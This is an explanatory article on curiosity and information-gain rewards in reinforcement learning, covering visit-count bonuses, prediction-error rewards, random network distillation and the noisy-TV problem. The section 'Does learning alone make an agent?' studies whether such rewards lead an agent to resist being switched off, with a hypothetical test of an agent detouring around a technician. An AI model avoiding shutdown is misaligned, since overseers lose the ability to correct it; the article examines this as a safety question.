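# Curiosity and information-gain rewards in reinforcement learning, and whether they make an agent

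## Rewarding an agent for learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. A designer usually sets the reward, such as points in a game or metres walked by a robot. A curiosity reward instead comes from the agent's own predictions or beliefs. The agent receives it for encountering things it cannot yet predict, or for getting better at predicting them. Researchers often add a curiosity reward to the reward for an ordinary task to help the agent explore, and they have also trained some agents on curiosity alone. One question for AI safety is whether a reward for learning is enough by itself to make an agent persist, reshape its surroundings and keep people from switching it off.

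### A row of ten rooms

An agent might start in the first of ten rooms in a row. At each step it chooses one of two actions: "forward", which moves it to the next room, or "back", which returns it to room one. When it reaches room ten, it receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. Every other move earns no reward. The state is the room the agent is in. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action based on what it has observed, such as "always go forward" or "toss a coin".

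Training tries to maximize the return, which is the discounted sum of future rewards. Each reward is multiplied by the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, once for every step of delay. "Always go forward" earns its one reward on the ninth step, so its return is γ⁸, which is 0.92 when γ is 0.99, 0.43 when γ is 0.9, and 0.004 when γ is 0.5. When γ is near 1, the agent has a long horizon and distant rewards are worth working towards, but when γ is near 0, almost nothing beyond the next step matters.

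An untrained agent can find room ten only by chance. A coin-tossing policy needs nine forwards in a row, which takes 1,022 steps on average. With thirty rooms, the average passes a billion. In *VIME*, Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016) point to a well-known problem of this type, the n-chain, where one common form of random exploration needs training time exponential in the number of states. They also tried plain random noise on three simulated control tasks with sparse reward, meaning reward that comes rarely and only after long stretches of behaviour. The agent was rewarded only when a car escaped a valley in one task, a pole pointed upwards in another, and a running "cheetah" got more than five units ahead in the third. With random noise, it almost never reached any of these goals. Until the first reward arrives, the agent has no feedback on which of its failed attempts was better.

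### Paying for exploration

The usual remedy is a second reward. The extrinsic reward is the one that the designer sets for the task. The intrinsic reward is one that the agent computes from its own predictions, beliefs or record of visits. Training then uses their weighted sum:

total reward = extrinsic reward + η × intrinsic reward

Here η (eta) sets how much exploring counts against the task. An intrinsic reward in this supporting role is an exploration bonus.

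The simplest bonus is 1/N for the Nth visit to a state. In the row of rooms, the agent gets a bonus of 1 the first time it enters room two, 1/2 the second time, and so on. The furthest room it has reached is always the one it has visited least, so it is rewarded for going forward long before room ten comes into reach. But counting fails in bigger worlds. Houthooft and colleagues give the example of a simulated two-legged walker whose states and actions together take 26 numbers to describe. Even with each number divided into just ten bins, the table of counts would need 10²⁶ entries.

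Curiosity rewards replace the table with a learned model of the environment. Often this is a forward model, which predicts the next observation from the current one and an action. The reward can be the model's error, how much that error falls over time (learning progress), how much several models trained on the same experience disagree, or how much information an observation adds to the agent's beliefs.

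Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observe that adding a bonus to the task reward changes the problem. The best policy for the sum may not be the best policy for the task, so the bonus should fade to zero once the agent understands its surroundings. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) argues against training a policy on such bonuses at all, because the policy has to optimize a reward that keeps changing as the agent learns. That is a fair complaint about efficiency for someone who only wants the task done. It also means the agent can never settle into a fixed behavior, because it stops being rewarded for what it has mastered.

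When the extrinsic reward is zero, the agent has only the intrinsic reward, and there is no task for it to be distracted from. An agent with the 1/N bonus will still reach room ten, but it gets no more reward there than in any other room with as few visits. If the reward depends only on what the agent learns, and not on which state the world ends up in, it is an epistemic objective.

Agents with no extrinsic reward also exist outside toy worlds. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) describe WorldLLM, which keeps plain-language hypotheses about how its environment responds, revises them as it goes, and chooses its actions using only intrinsic signals. They consider it an exception, arguing that most agents built on language models only vary how they sample from a model that stays fixed while they work, and never act to improve a prediction.

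### Measuring what an agent learns

Rewarding an agent for learning requires a unit of learning, and information theory provides one, the bit. The entropy of a set of possible outcomes measures how uncertain the result is. It is the sum of p log₂(1/p) over all the outcomes, where p is each outcome's probability. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47. Ten equally likely outcomes have about 3.32 bits, and *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) uses this figure to show that entropy grows as probability spreads over more outcomes.

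Beliefs have entropy too. Suppose an agent holds a coin that is either fair or two-headed, and thinks the two equally likely. This belief, held before seeing any evidence, is called the prior, and it has an entropy of 1 bit. The agent flips the coin once and sees heads. A two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair one does so half the time, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the coin is two-headed rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The updated belief is called the posterior, and it has an entropy of 0.92 bits.

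The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far a belief has moved. It is the sum, over all hypotheses, of the new probability times log₂(new/old). Heads moves the agent's belief by only 0.08 bits, while tails would have moved it by a full bit, since one tail proves that the coin is fair. (If old and new were swapped, the divergence after tails would be infinite.) When the divergence is used to measure how much the agent learned from one observation, it is called the information gain. Its average over the possible outcomes equals the expected fall in entropy.

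Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more experience can remove it, whereas aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment and remains no matter how much data the agent collects. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary can answer only the question about the word.

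A flip of the unknown coin involves both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, so the agent gives heads a probability of 3/4, which makes 0.81 bits of uncertainty. On average, 0.50 bits of that is aleatoric, because a fair coin has one bit of randomness and a two-headed coin has none. The other 0.31 bits is epistemic, and it equals the average information gain from the flip. If the coin lands tails, the agent knows it is fair and has nothing more to learn about it, but the next flip is still uncertain by a full bit. A reward for surprise would therefore continue on every later flip, while a reward for learning would be zero.

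The split is less clean than the example suggests. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, complain that researchers use "epistemic" for several different quantities, and they show that the calculation above only estimates how much further data would help, sometimes poorly. It gives 0.50 bits for the coin's randomness, which is actually either 0 bits or 1. What counts as irreducible also depends on what the learner can observe. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two overlapping classes of data that the learner can separate once it has a second measurement of each item. So the same event may be noise to an agent with poor sensors and informative to one with better sensors.

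A reward for surprise can lead an agent to miss the only thing worth knowing. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, imagine a machine whose alarm rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice. It can inspect the machine, which reveals at once whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display dark from then on, or it can keep the display on, which answers every button press with random digits and colours. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, so it can learn nothing from watching it. Viteri and colleagues prove that the policies that earn the most from a reward for surprise are exactly those that skip the inspection, at every discount factor between 0 and 1. Their example is related to the noisy-TV problem, in which a curious agent is drawn to a screen full of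 static.

### Where the idea comes from

The practice of scoring an experiment by what it teaches began in statistics. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used Claude Shannon's work on information to measure how much an experiment adds to what the experimenter already knows, expressed as a prior. He applied the measure to designing experiments whose aim is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world", which is an epistemic objective. The statistician chooses among available experiments, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent may need many steps to reach a place where an experiment is possible, and each action along the way can make other experiments possible or impossible.

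Belikov credits the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first formal computational methods for artificial curiosity. In *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991), Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a controller whenever its forward model made a wrong prediction. As the model learns, its predictions improve, the reward shrinks, and the controller gets "bored" and moves on. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, a companion paper from the same year, describes a flaw in this method. Where the environment is partly random, the model keeps making errors, so the controller stays with the randomness. Schmidhuber instead rewarded changes in how reliable the predictions were, and added this reward to the external reinforcement, "if there is any", so the method already allowed for an agent with no external task. He tested it in a small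 world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly predictable. The model's error on the predictable part fell up to ten times faster than under random search, which is a weak baseline. The curious controller did better because it found the states where the model could still learn and concentrated on them.

### Does learning alone make an agent?

Schmidhuber's controller already chose where to go based on what it would learn there. An agent rewarded only for learning may also do better if it secures time, access and a machine that keeps running, because learning requires all three. This could happen even though its objective looks harmless because it gives the agent no stake in how the world turns out. Things an agent pursues because they help with something else are called instrumental goals, and staying switched on is the standard example. Whether learning rewards produce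 such goals matters because some AI safety researchers propose systems that predict and pick experiments but have no goals of their own. If picking experiments for what they teach already gives a system reasons to protect its own operation, then it would have goals.

Training may not produce the behaviour that a reward favours. Viteri and colleagues, for instance, study the policies that would earn the most from a given reward, and set aside whether any learning algorithm would find them. A proof about the best policy shows which behaviour the reward favours, but it takes an experiment to show whether a real agent, with limited training and a discount factor below 1, learns it.

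Three kinds of behaviour would be signs of agency in the worrying sense, and the row of rooms gives a simple example of each. The first is persistence through obstacles over many steps. An agent shows this if it repeatedly falls back to room one and still sets out for a room it has never seen, provided it gets no reward along the way. If each room on the route gives a small reward, the agent may only be following the nearest one.

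The second is changing the environment so that later reward becomes possible. Suppose room four holds a wedge that would stop "back" from sending the agent all the way to the start. Fetching the wedge gives no reward in itself and takes extra steps. An agent that fetches it anyway, because the rooms beyond eight are then easier to explore, has used part of its environment as a means to later reward.

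The third is avoiding being stopped or reset. A test could place a technician in room six who sometimes switches the agent off, and add a longer route around the room. Taking the detour counts only if the agent does it to protect the learning that a shutdown would cut short, not because the route is new. If the agent's reward is novelty, those two motives are hard to tell apart from its behavior.

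## Prediction error as a reward

The simplest curiosity reward is still the one Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, a reward for the forward model's errors. Later researchers applied it to agents that learn from images, such as video game screens.

### One step of the loop

The agent observes a state s, and its policy picks an action a, which brings the environment to a new state s′. The forward model receives s and a, but not s′, and predicts the features of s′. Features are a short list of numbers, written φ(s′), that a network computes from an observation. The agent compares the prediction, φ̂(s′), with the features of what it actually sees next. Its reward is half the squared distance between the two lists:

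r = ½ ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

The reward is half the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the predicted and actual lists. The forward model then trains on the same transition and gets a little better at predicting that move. The policy trains on the reward, which makes actions that led to large errors more likely. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) used this formula, scaled by the weight η, in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*.

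In the row of ten rooms, suppose that each room has two features, that those of room two are (0.6, 0.8), and that the untrained model predicts (0, 0). The first time the agent goes forward from room one, the squared error is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and the reward is half that, 0.5. Suppose also that training after each visit closes half the gap between the prediction and the truth. On the second visit, the model predicts (0.3, 0.4) and the reward is 0.125. The reward falls to 0.031 on the third visit and 0.008 on the fourth. If the model is still untrained on room three, the agent's first step into it earns about 0.5, 64 times as much as its fourth visit to room two.

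How quickly the reward for visiting a place shrinks depends on how fast the model learns and what else it has seen. A network trained on one room also predicts similar rooms better, so a room that looks familiar earns little reward even on the first visit, whereas a table of visit counts treats every state as separate. This generalization matters for images, since an agent may never see exactly the same one twice.

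Squared error also measures surprise. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) defines the reward as −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the features that occurred. If the model's forecast is a bell curve of fixed width, this reduces to squared error. So, as with any reward for surprise, an agent can keep earning it from random outcomes indefinitely.

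### What the model should predict

The model could predict the next image pixel by pixel. Pathak and colleagues give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. Its model cannot predict where each leaf will be, so the error stays high and the agent keeps watching, although the leaves make no difference to anything it does.

Prediction error measured in pixels also gives large objects more weight than important ones. The images in their experiments are 42 by 42 pixels, or 1,764 in total. If a tree fills a quarter of the image and the model is off by 0.2 on each of its pixels, the squared error is about 17.6. If a nine-pixel key appears unexpectedly and the model is off by 1 on each of its pixels, the key adds only 9.

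Burda and colleagues list three properties that features should have. Compact features are few and leave out irrelevant detail, so the forward model can learn to predict them. Sufficient features keep all the important information, which matters because the agent gets no reward for discovering anything its features omit. Stable features do not change during training, which removes one cause of changing rewards. None of the four kinds of features they compared is certain to have all three properties.

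| Features | What they are | Compact | Sufficient | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | The image itself | No | Yes | Yes |
| Random | Output of a network with random weights that never trains | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |
| Variational autoencoder | Output of a network that learns to summarize each image in a few numbers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inverse dynamics | Output of a network that learns to tell which action the agent took | Yes | Maybe | No |

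They trained agents with each kind of feature, using curiosity as the only reward, on Super Mario Bros. and eight games for the Atari 2600, an old home console whose games are a standard benchmark. Pixels did badly in all of them. The autoencoder did no better than the random or inverse-dynamics features and was somewhat unstable. Random features did surprisingly well, probably because the forward model had a fixed target to learn. On a larger set of 48 Atari games, the inverse-dynamics features beat them in only 55%, though they seemed to carry over better to new levels of Mario. Random features may be enough when the images are simple and the agent stays where it trained.

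*Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) had already used learned features, which came from an autoencoder. One version trained the autoencoder once, on 250,000 frames of random play. The other retrained it regularly on the latest 250,000 frames, which kept the features relevant but made them less stable. The bonuses beat three other exploration methods on 7 of 14 Atari games, by a measure that favours fast learning.

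### Features of what the agent controls

Pathak and colleagues wanted features that represent whatever the agent controls and whatever affects it, such as a vehicle with another driver, but leave out everything else, such as moving leaves. They trained an inverse model to predict the action taken between s and s′ from the features of both. Accurate predictions require features that show how an action such as "forward" changes the image. The leaves move the same way whatever the agent does, so encoding them doesn't help predict the action. Nothing in the training therefore pushes the network to encode them, and the forward model doesn't have to predict them.

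The inverse and forward models train together, with 80% of the weight on the inverse model's error and 20% on the forward model's. Without the inverse model's error, the network could make every forward prediction perfect by giving all observations the same features, and the reward would fall to zero.

The method does not fully achieve what Pathak and colleagues wanted, though. The learned features can leave out things that affect the agent but do not respond to its actions, just as they leave out the leaves, which is why the table gives inverse dynamics only a "maybe" for sufficiency. For example, the technician in room six, the only person who can switch the agent off, comes and goes regardless of what the agent does. The technician would still appear in the policy's input, but the agent might get no reward for learning to predict them.

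Pathak and colleagues' main test was a maze in the first-person game Doom, with nine rooms joined by corridors. The agent earned a reward of 1 for finding a vest and nothing otherwise. When it started 270 steps from the vest by the shortest route, a standard learning algorithm failed, but the same algorithm learned the task with either pixel curiosity or inverse-dynamics curiosity added. From 350 steps away, only the agent with inverse-dynamics features succeeded, with a perfect score in two runs, though they ran each method only three times. As a control, they replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers, and no agent found the vest.

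They then covered 40% of the agent's view with white noise and repeated the 270-step task. The inverse-dynamics agent still got a perfect score, while the pixel agent did much worse than before. The method can handle this noise because the agent has no influence over it. They also compared their agent with VIME, which rewards information gain, and reported a score of 100% against VIME's 46%. But VIME's figure came from another paper and a different learning algorithm, so the comparison is weak evidence about which reward is better.

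Pathak and colleagues also ran experiments with no reward from the environment. In Super Mario Bros., the agent crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies. They suggest that an agent that dies early sees only a small part of the game, which soon becomes familiar, so it has to stay alive to keep getting reward. If so, this is a small case of survival as an instrumental goal, but they offer it only as one possible reason. The agent never got past a pit 38% of the way through the level. Jumping it takes 15 to 20 key presses in a precise order, and the agent died on every failed attempt without seeing any sign that there was something on the other side.

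More training on curiosity can also erase skills that an agent learned from it. Pathak and colleagues moved the agent from the first level to the third, where it covered an average distance of 319 with no further training. After extra training there on curiosity alone, it covered only 98. It had reached a point it could not pass and everything before that point was familiar, so it received almost no reward and its policy got worse. They compare this to boredom. On the second level, where the agent could still make progress, the same extra training raised the distance from 32 to 466.

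### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, dropped the forward model altogether. Their method, RND, uses two networks. The target network gets random weights at the start and never changes. It turns each observation x into a list of numbers f(x) that have no meaning of their own. The predictor network trains on the agent's observations to produce the same list, and the reward is its error:

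r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

Here f̂(x) is the predictor's output. The predictor is accurate on images like those it has trained on and inaccurate on unfamiliar ones, so its error measures novelty. Burda and colleagues checked this by training a predictor on handwritten zeros mixed with one other digit. The more examples of the other digit it had seen, the smaller its error on new examples of that digit. If the predictor copied the target's weights exactly, it would be right about every image, including those it had never seen, and the reward would disappear. Ordinary training did not produce such a copy in this experiment.

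They trace prediction error to four sources:

- **Too little data.** The model has seen few similar examples. This is epistemic uncertainty, and it is what an exploring agent should look for.
- **Randomness.** The right answer varies by chance, which is aleatoric uncertainty.
- **The wrong model.** The model lacks information it needs, or is too simple to represent the answer.
- **Failed training.** The model could represent the answer, but training does not find it.

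A forward model's prediction error can come from too little training data on similar inputs, randomness in what it predicts, a model that lacks the information or capacity to predict correctly, or failed training. Random network distillation (RND) removes the errors caused by randomness and an inadequate model by design, because its target network always gives the same output for the same image and its predictor is able to represent that output. Failed training remains a source of error, and a screen of static can still look new in every frame.

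The agent also received the game score, which Burda and colleagues kept separate from the novelty reward. Training a policy usually involves a value function, which estimates the return from the current state. The return is a sum of rewards, so it can be split into a part from the game and a part from novelty. They had the network estimate each part separately and added the two estimates together.

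This let them treat the two returns differently. The game return stops at "game over", because otherwise the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever. The novelty return continues from one game to the next, because whatever the agent has not seen will still be there next time. Dying then loses the agent only the time it takes to get back through familiar rooms, so a risky jump towards an unseen room can be worthwhile.

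The two returns also had different discount factors, 0.999 for the game return and 0.99 for the novelty return. A reward 1,000 steps away therefore kept 37% of its value in the game return and 0.004% in the novelty return. Raising the novelty discount factor to 0.999 made the agent perform worse. Separate estimates alone did not help when both returns stopped at "game over".

The best-known result is from Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an explorer climbs through rooms full of deadly obstacles. Even a very good player goes hundreds of steps between rewards. Earlier methods without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state had found about half of the first level's 24 rooms. The best agent trained with random network distillation (RND) often found 22, and occasionally finished the level. RND's mean score was 8,152, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm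 without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. Most of these experiments used 1.97 billion frames of play.

Burda and colleagues also replaced RND with a forward-model bonus and left the rest of the agent unchanged. The score fell to 400, because the agent kept moving back and forth between two rooms where random noise in the controls made the outcome unpredictable. RND raised the score from 105 to 8,666 on Private Eye and from 0 to 1,859 on Venture, but the agent earned nothing on Pitfall!, and RND made little difference on Gravitar and Solaris.

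Once the agent had collected all the game rewards it could reliably get, it often began playing with danger, jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping in and out between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience, so the predictor's error on them stays high.

The agent was much worse at planning ahead. To finish the first level, it must enter a room behind two locked doors. The level has six doors and only four keys, and each key works once, so the agent has to walk past two doors it could open for an immediate reward and save the keys for later. Saving a key is a simple case of using part of the environment as a means to later reward, and the agent did it only rarely, by chance. Burda and colleagues conclude that RND can handle local decisions, such as whether to touch an object, but not coordinated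 decisions over a long stretch of the game.

### What has surpassed RND

RND's score was a record in 2018, but other methods have since passed it by a wide margin. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argue in *First return, then explore* that agents which explore in the usual way lose track of promising places, and that their random actions keep them from getting back. Their method, Go-Explore, saves the situations it has reached in an archive. It resets the game to one of them, explores from there with random actions, and adds whatever it finds to the archive. A policy then learns to reproduce the best routes under noisy conditions.

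Go-Explore scored 43,791 on Montezuma's Revenge. When Ecoffet and colleagues also gave it the game character's room, position, level and keys, it scored 1,731,645, which beats the human record of 1.2 million.

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* keeps RND's error but doesn't use it as a reward. Many copies of the game run at once, and each plays almost at random. When a copy loses a life, it restarts from the surviving copy with the highest score, or the highest RND error if scores are tied. A policy then learns from the best routes. Its mean score was 196,312 on Montezuma's Revenge and 101,972 on Pitfall!, and without the RND error the search failed. This suggests that RND was a good guide to where to explore, and that much of the effort went into training a policy to maximize its reward.

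Both methods achieved these scores by returning the game to a saved state at any time, which is easy in a simulator but often impractical on a physical robot. An agent that cannot do this has to get back to the edge of what it has explored through its own actions. In the same comparison, the best score on Montezuma's Revenge from an agent trained on a curiosity reward was about 14,500, achieved by BYOL-Hindsight. This was higher than RND's score but far below those of the search methods.

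### Do bonuses help across Atari?

Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested whether bonuses help beyond Montezuma's Revenge by running five versions of a standard agent, Rainbow, on 60 Atari games. Four versions each used a different bonus: RND, the curiosity reward of Pathak and colleagues, and two bonuses that estimate visit counts. The fifth, the baseline, used ε-greedy exploration, which takes a random action a small fraction of the time (1% after early training) and otherwise the action the agent rates best.

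On Montezuma's Revenge, RND and the two older counting bonuses all averaged close to 5,000 points, far above the baseline, with RND no better than the other two. Pathak and colleagues' reward was only slightly better than the baseline. On six other games with sparse rewards, the bonuses made no visible difference overall, and ε-greedy exploration clearly did best on Gravitar.

Across all 60 games, the gains on some were about as large as the losses on others. After 50 million frames, for instance, one counting bonus scored 19,228 on Seaquest, compared with 4,916 for the baseline, but RND scored 2,087 on Chopper Command, compared with 6,438 for the baseline. Taïga and colleagues retuned RND and one of the counting bonuses on five other games, and they also trained for a billion frames instead of 200 million. Neither the retuning nor the longer training changed the overall result, although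 RND kept improving on Montezuma's Revenge.

They suggest that Rainbow may already do part of a bonus's job, because it stores its experience and trains more often on the important parts. It can therefore learn from a rare event without a reward for going back to it. Their test left out the other techniques that Burda and colleagues had combined with RND, so it shows what the bonus does by itself and may underrate the full RND agent.

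*Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (2020) compared methods on 57 Atari games and found that intrinsic rewards often did better on the hard-exploration games but significantly worse on the rest. In *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), all the bonuses scored about the same on Montezuma's Revenge, and a new counting bonus beat RND only when the controls were noisier. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) describes DreamerV2, which learns inside a world model without an exploration bonus and scored roughly the same on Montezuma's Revenge as an agent using Pathak and colleagues' reward.

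A prediction-error bonus is worth adding for an agent with a task when random actions almost never reach the task's reward, but it can make the agent do worse at the task when they reach it more often.

### Bonuses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still developing new bonuses for games. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) uses one based on learning progress. Its agent starts to score on Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while an agent trained with RND needs 50 million.

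Intrinsic rewards can also train skills instead of the main policy. Wayfarer, the agent in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026), learns features that change slowly during play, because these tend to track large-scale progress, such as movement from one region to another. Each skill earns reward for raising or lowering one feature. The main policy decides when to use a skill and is trained only on the game score.

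A countdown timer also changes slowly, and a skill could earn reward from it without doing anything. Wayfarer avoids this with inverse-dynamics prediction, much as Pathak and colleagues used it to ignore the leaves. Wayfarer's main policy has a separate network that can still use the timer, so leaving the timer out of the skills' features does less harm.

On a set of ten difficult Atari games, Wayfarer does better than earlier agents that also learn from one running copy of a game. But no agent in the comparison, including Wayfarer, scored above zero on Pitfall!. In Private Eye, early in training, one skill took the investigator to a gun about 600 correct decisions away. The skill earns a little reward whenever its feature moves in the right direction, so what looks like persistence may only be following the nearest reward.

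Researchers have also used bonuses to train language models. Amayuelas and colleagues discuss two examples. Curiosity-Driven Exploration (CDE) gives a bonus for responses with high perplexity, meaning those to which the model assigns low probability. CoVo combines such a bonus with a reward for consistent reasoning.

Amayuelas and colleagues accept that varied answers widen the search and help a model out of dead ends, but they argue that producing them is not curiosity. A forward model's error measures how far its prediction was from what happened in the environment, whereas perplexity measures how unlikely the model's own text was under its predictions. High perplexity therefore shows that the text is unusual, not that the model was wrong about anything.

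They would call an agent curious only if it predicts how its environment will respond to its actions, improves those predictions from what it observes, chooses actions because it expects them to improve its predictions, and keeps the improvement after the observations have left its context window (the text the model can take in at one time). An agent that is curious in an open-ended way must also choose its own questions.

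One example is an agent that studies a new material. It could sample, generating many hypotheses and testing them in any order. A curious agent would instead work out what each hypothesis predicts for each possible experiment, then run the experiment it expects to learn the most from.

One reply is that language models do learn while they work, because every result they read improves their later predictions. Amayuelas and colleagues largely accept this, but answer that the model does not choose its actions to improve its predictions, and that the improvement is lost when the text leaves the context window. The first objection seems stronger, since an agent that picks informative experiments was still curious when it picked them, even if it later forgets the results.

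They also propose a test for choice. When several actions are about equally useful for the task, a curious agent should prefer the most informative one, and this preference should disappear when researchers remove the intrinsic reward.

Their definition could also exclude RND. Its predictor imitates a random network and does not forecast what the agent's actions will do, so on a strict reading RND fails the first condition. Still, RND is more like a forward model than like a perplexity bonus, because an RND agent has to reach unfamiliar observations to earn its reward, whereas a language model can raise its perplexity without interacting with any environment.

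## The noisy-TV problem and rewards for learning progress

A reward for prediction error works as long as errors shrink with practice, but some errors never do. Suppose that room one of the ten rooms holds a fair coin, and that the agent can stay there and flip it. Heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, and the forward model predicts a number q before each flip. Its average squared error is

½(1 − q)² + ½q² = 0.25 + (q − 0.5)²

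Training can reduce the second term to zero, which happens when the model always predicts 0.5. The 0.25 remains because that prediction is still off by 0.5 on every flip, even after the model has seen a million of them.

With the half-squared-error reward from the last section, the agent therefore gets 0.125 for every coin flip, forever. It gets 0.5 for its first visit to an unseen room, the same as for four flips. If it has to cross more than four familiar rooms to reach one last unseen room, it gets more reward by staying with the coin. So noise does the most harm when the agent must take many unrewarded steps to reach something new, because it could be collecting the coin's reward during those steps.

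An agent rewarded for prediction error earns more when what it sees is more random. A screen of 200 black-or-white pixels that change at random gives a squared error of 200 × 0.25 = 50 on every frame, even with the best possible predictions. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues point out that an agent with a perfect model still earns reward, equal on average to the entropy of what happens next, so it looks for the most random transitions it can find. This is the noisy-TV problem. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, a post about RND, compares the trapped agent to a gambler at a slot machine, though the agent earns reward on every pull.

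Caron and colleagues say that a bonus added to a task reward should fade to zero, but noise also keeps a prediction-error bonus from doing so. Information gain avoids this problem because it gives no reward for flips of a coin that the agent knows to be fair. Rewarding disagreement among models avoids it too, because models trained on the same flips all end up predicting 0.5.

### A TV with a remote control

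*Beyond Noisy-TVs* distinguishes noise that occurs regardless of what the agent does, such as a TV showing static, from noise that the agent's actions cause, such as a TV that changes channel when the agent presses a button. Inverse-dynamics features filter out the first kind but not the second.

The network behind these features learns to infer which action the agent took, and static, such as the white noise in Pathak and colleagues' Doom maze, doesn't help it do so. But if the agent has a remote control, one of its actions is "change the channel", and the clearest sign that it took that action is a different picture on the screen. The network processes each image separately, so it can detect the change only if its features contain something about the picture. The forward model then has to predict those features for a randomly chosen channel, so its error stays high.

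The same paper tests this with an agent that drives a car in a valley and observes only the car's position and velocity. In the noisy version, the agent has an extra action that freezes the car and replaces the observation with random numbers. With the possible states divided into 100 bins, an agent with inverse-dynamics curiosity visited 91% of the bins without the extra action and 13% with it, the largest drop among the seven methods tested.

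The same trap can occur in ordinary games without a TV, and it explains why the forward-model agent shuttled between two rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. Experimenters often make the game repeat the agent's previous action at random, so that the agent cannot memorize a sequence of moves. An extra step changes little on the screen in the middle of a room, but at a doorway it determines which room the agent sees next. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Private Eye and Pitfall!. In each game, slightly random controls were enough because the agent could go where the randomness had the most effect.

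### Errors that look like noise

An event can follow strict rules and still be unpredictable to a particular model. Burda and colleagues write that the wrong model or failed training, two of the sources of error from the last section, can cause "exactly the same problem" as randomness.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the screen shows how many keys the agent holds but not which doors it has opened elsewhere. Because its observations are incomplete, a model given only the current screen may be unable to predict whether the next room's door will be open, even though the game has already determined this. A model with a memory of earlier screens could predict it.

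Other rules are too complex to learn. A pseudorandom number generator computes each number exactly from its internal state, but a small network trained on its output will not find the rule. To that network, the output is as unpredictable as coin flips, so a reward for prediction error will keep the agent watching it just as long.

### A maze with a television in it

Burda and colleagues had not seen the noisy-TV problem in the games of their large-scale study, so they built a simulated 3D maze of nine rooms to show it. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It started in the room furthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The agent never found the goal without a curiosity reward, but it typically learned to reach it every time when given one based on either random or inverse-dynamics features.

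They then put a TV in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically with both kinds of features, but in long enough runs, agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently.

One likely reason is the goal reward. Once an agent has reached the goal a few times by chance, that reward competes with the curiosity reward from watching the TV. An agent with only a curiosity reward would lack this competing reward, so the experiment probably understates how strongly a TV attracts such an agent.

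### Why RND still suffers

Burda and colleagues designed RND partly to escape this problem, but a test from 2025 shows that noise can attract an RND agent anyway.

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared RND with an agent that receives a goal state to reach but no reward. This agent learns which states tend to lead to which others, and moves towards whatever most resembles the goal in its learned features. States it passes through without finding the goal come to resemble the goal less, so the agent moves on to others. The RND agent received a reward for reaching the goal, plus its novelty bonus.

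Both agents had to cross a maze of four rooms from the top left to the bottom right. The observation included an extra number that changed at random at every step in the bottom-left room and was always zero in the other rooms. The RND agent spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in the noisy room as the goal-conditioned agent did, and this continued after it had found the goal.

To measure exploration, Bastankhah and colleagues divided the space into cells, counting different values of the random number as different cells, which raised the total from 121 to 371. After 300,000 steps, the RND agent had visited 91% of the cells and the goal-conditioned agent 36%, so much of the RND agent's exploration was of one room with different random numbers. Noise had a smaller effect on its task performance. The RND agent reached the goal in 90% of attempts without noise, and its success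 rate fell by about 11% with noise. The goal-conditioned agent's success rate started at 98% and fell by 8%. The goal-conditioned agent also has an advantage unrelated to noise, because it receives the goal state from the start.

RND removes randomness from its predictor's target, but not from the predictor's input images. Two hundred black-or-white pixels can form 2²⁰⁰ different frames, more than 10⁶⁰, so the agent will never see them all. The single random number in the four-room maze is a milder case, because a predictor could eventually learn its whole range.

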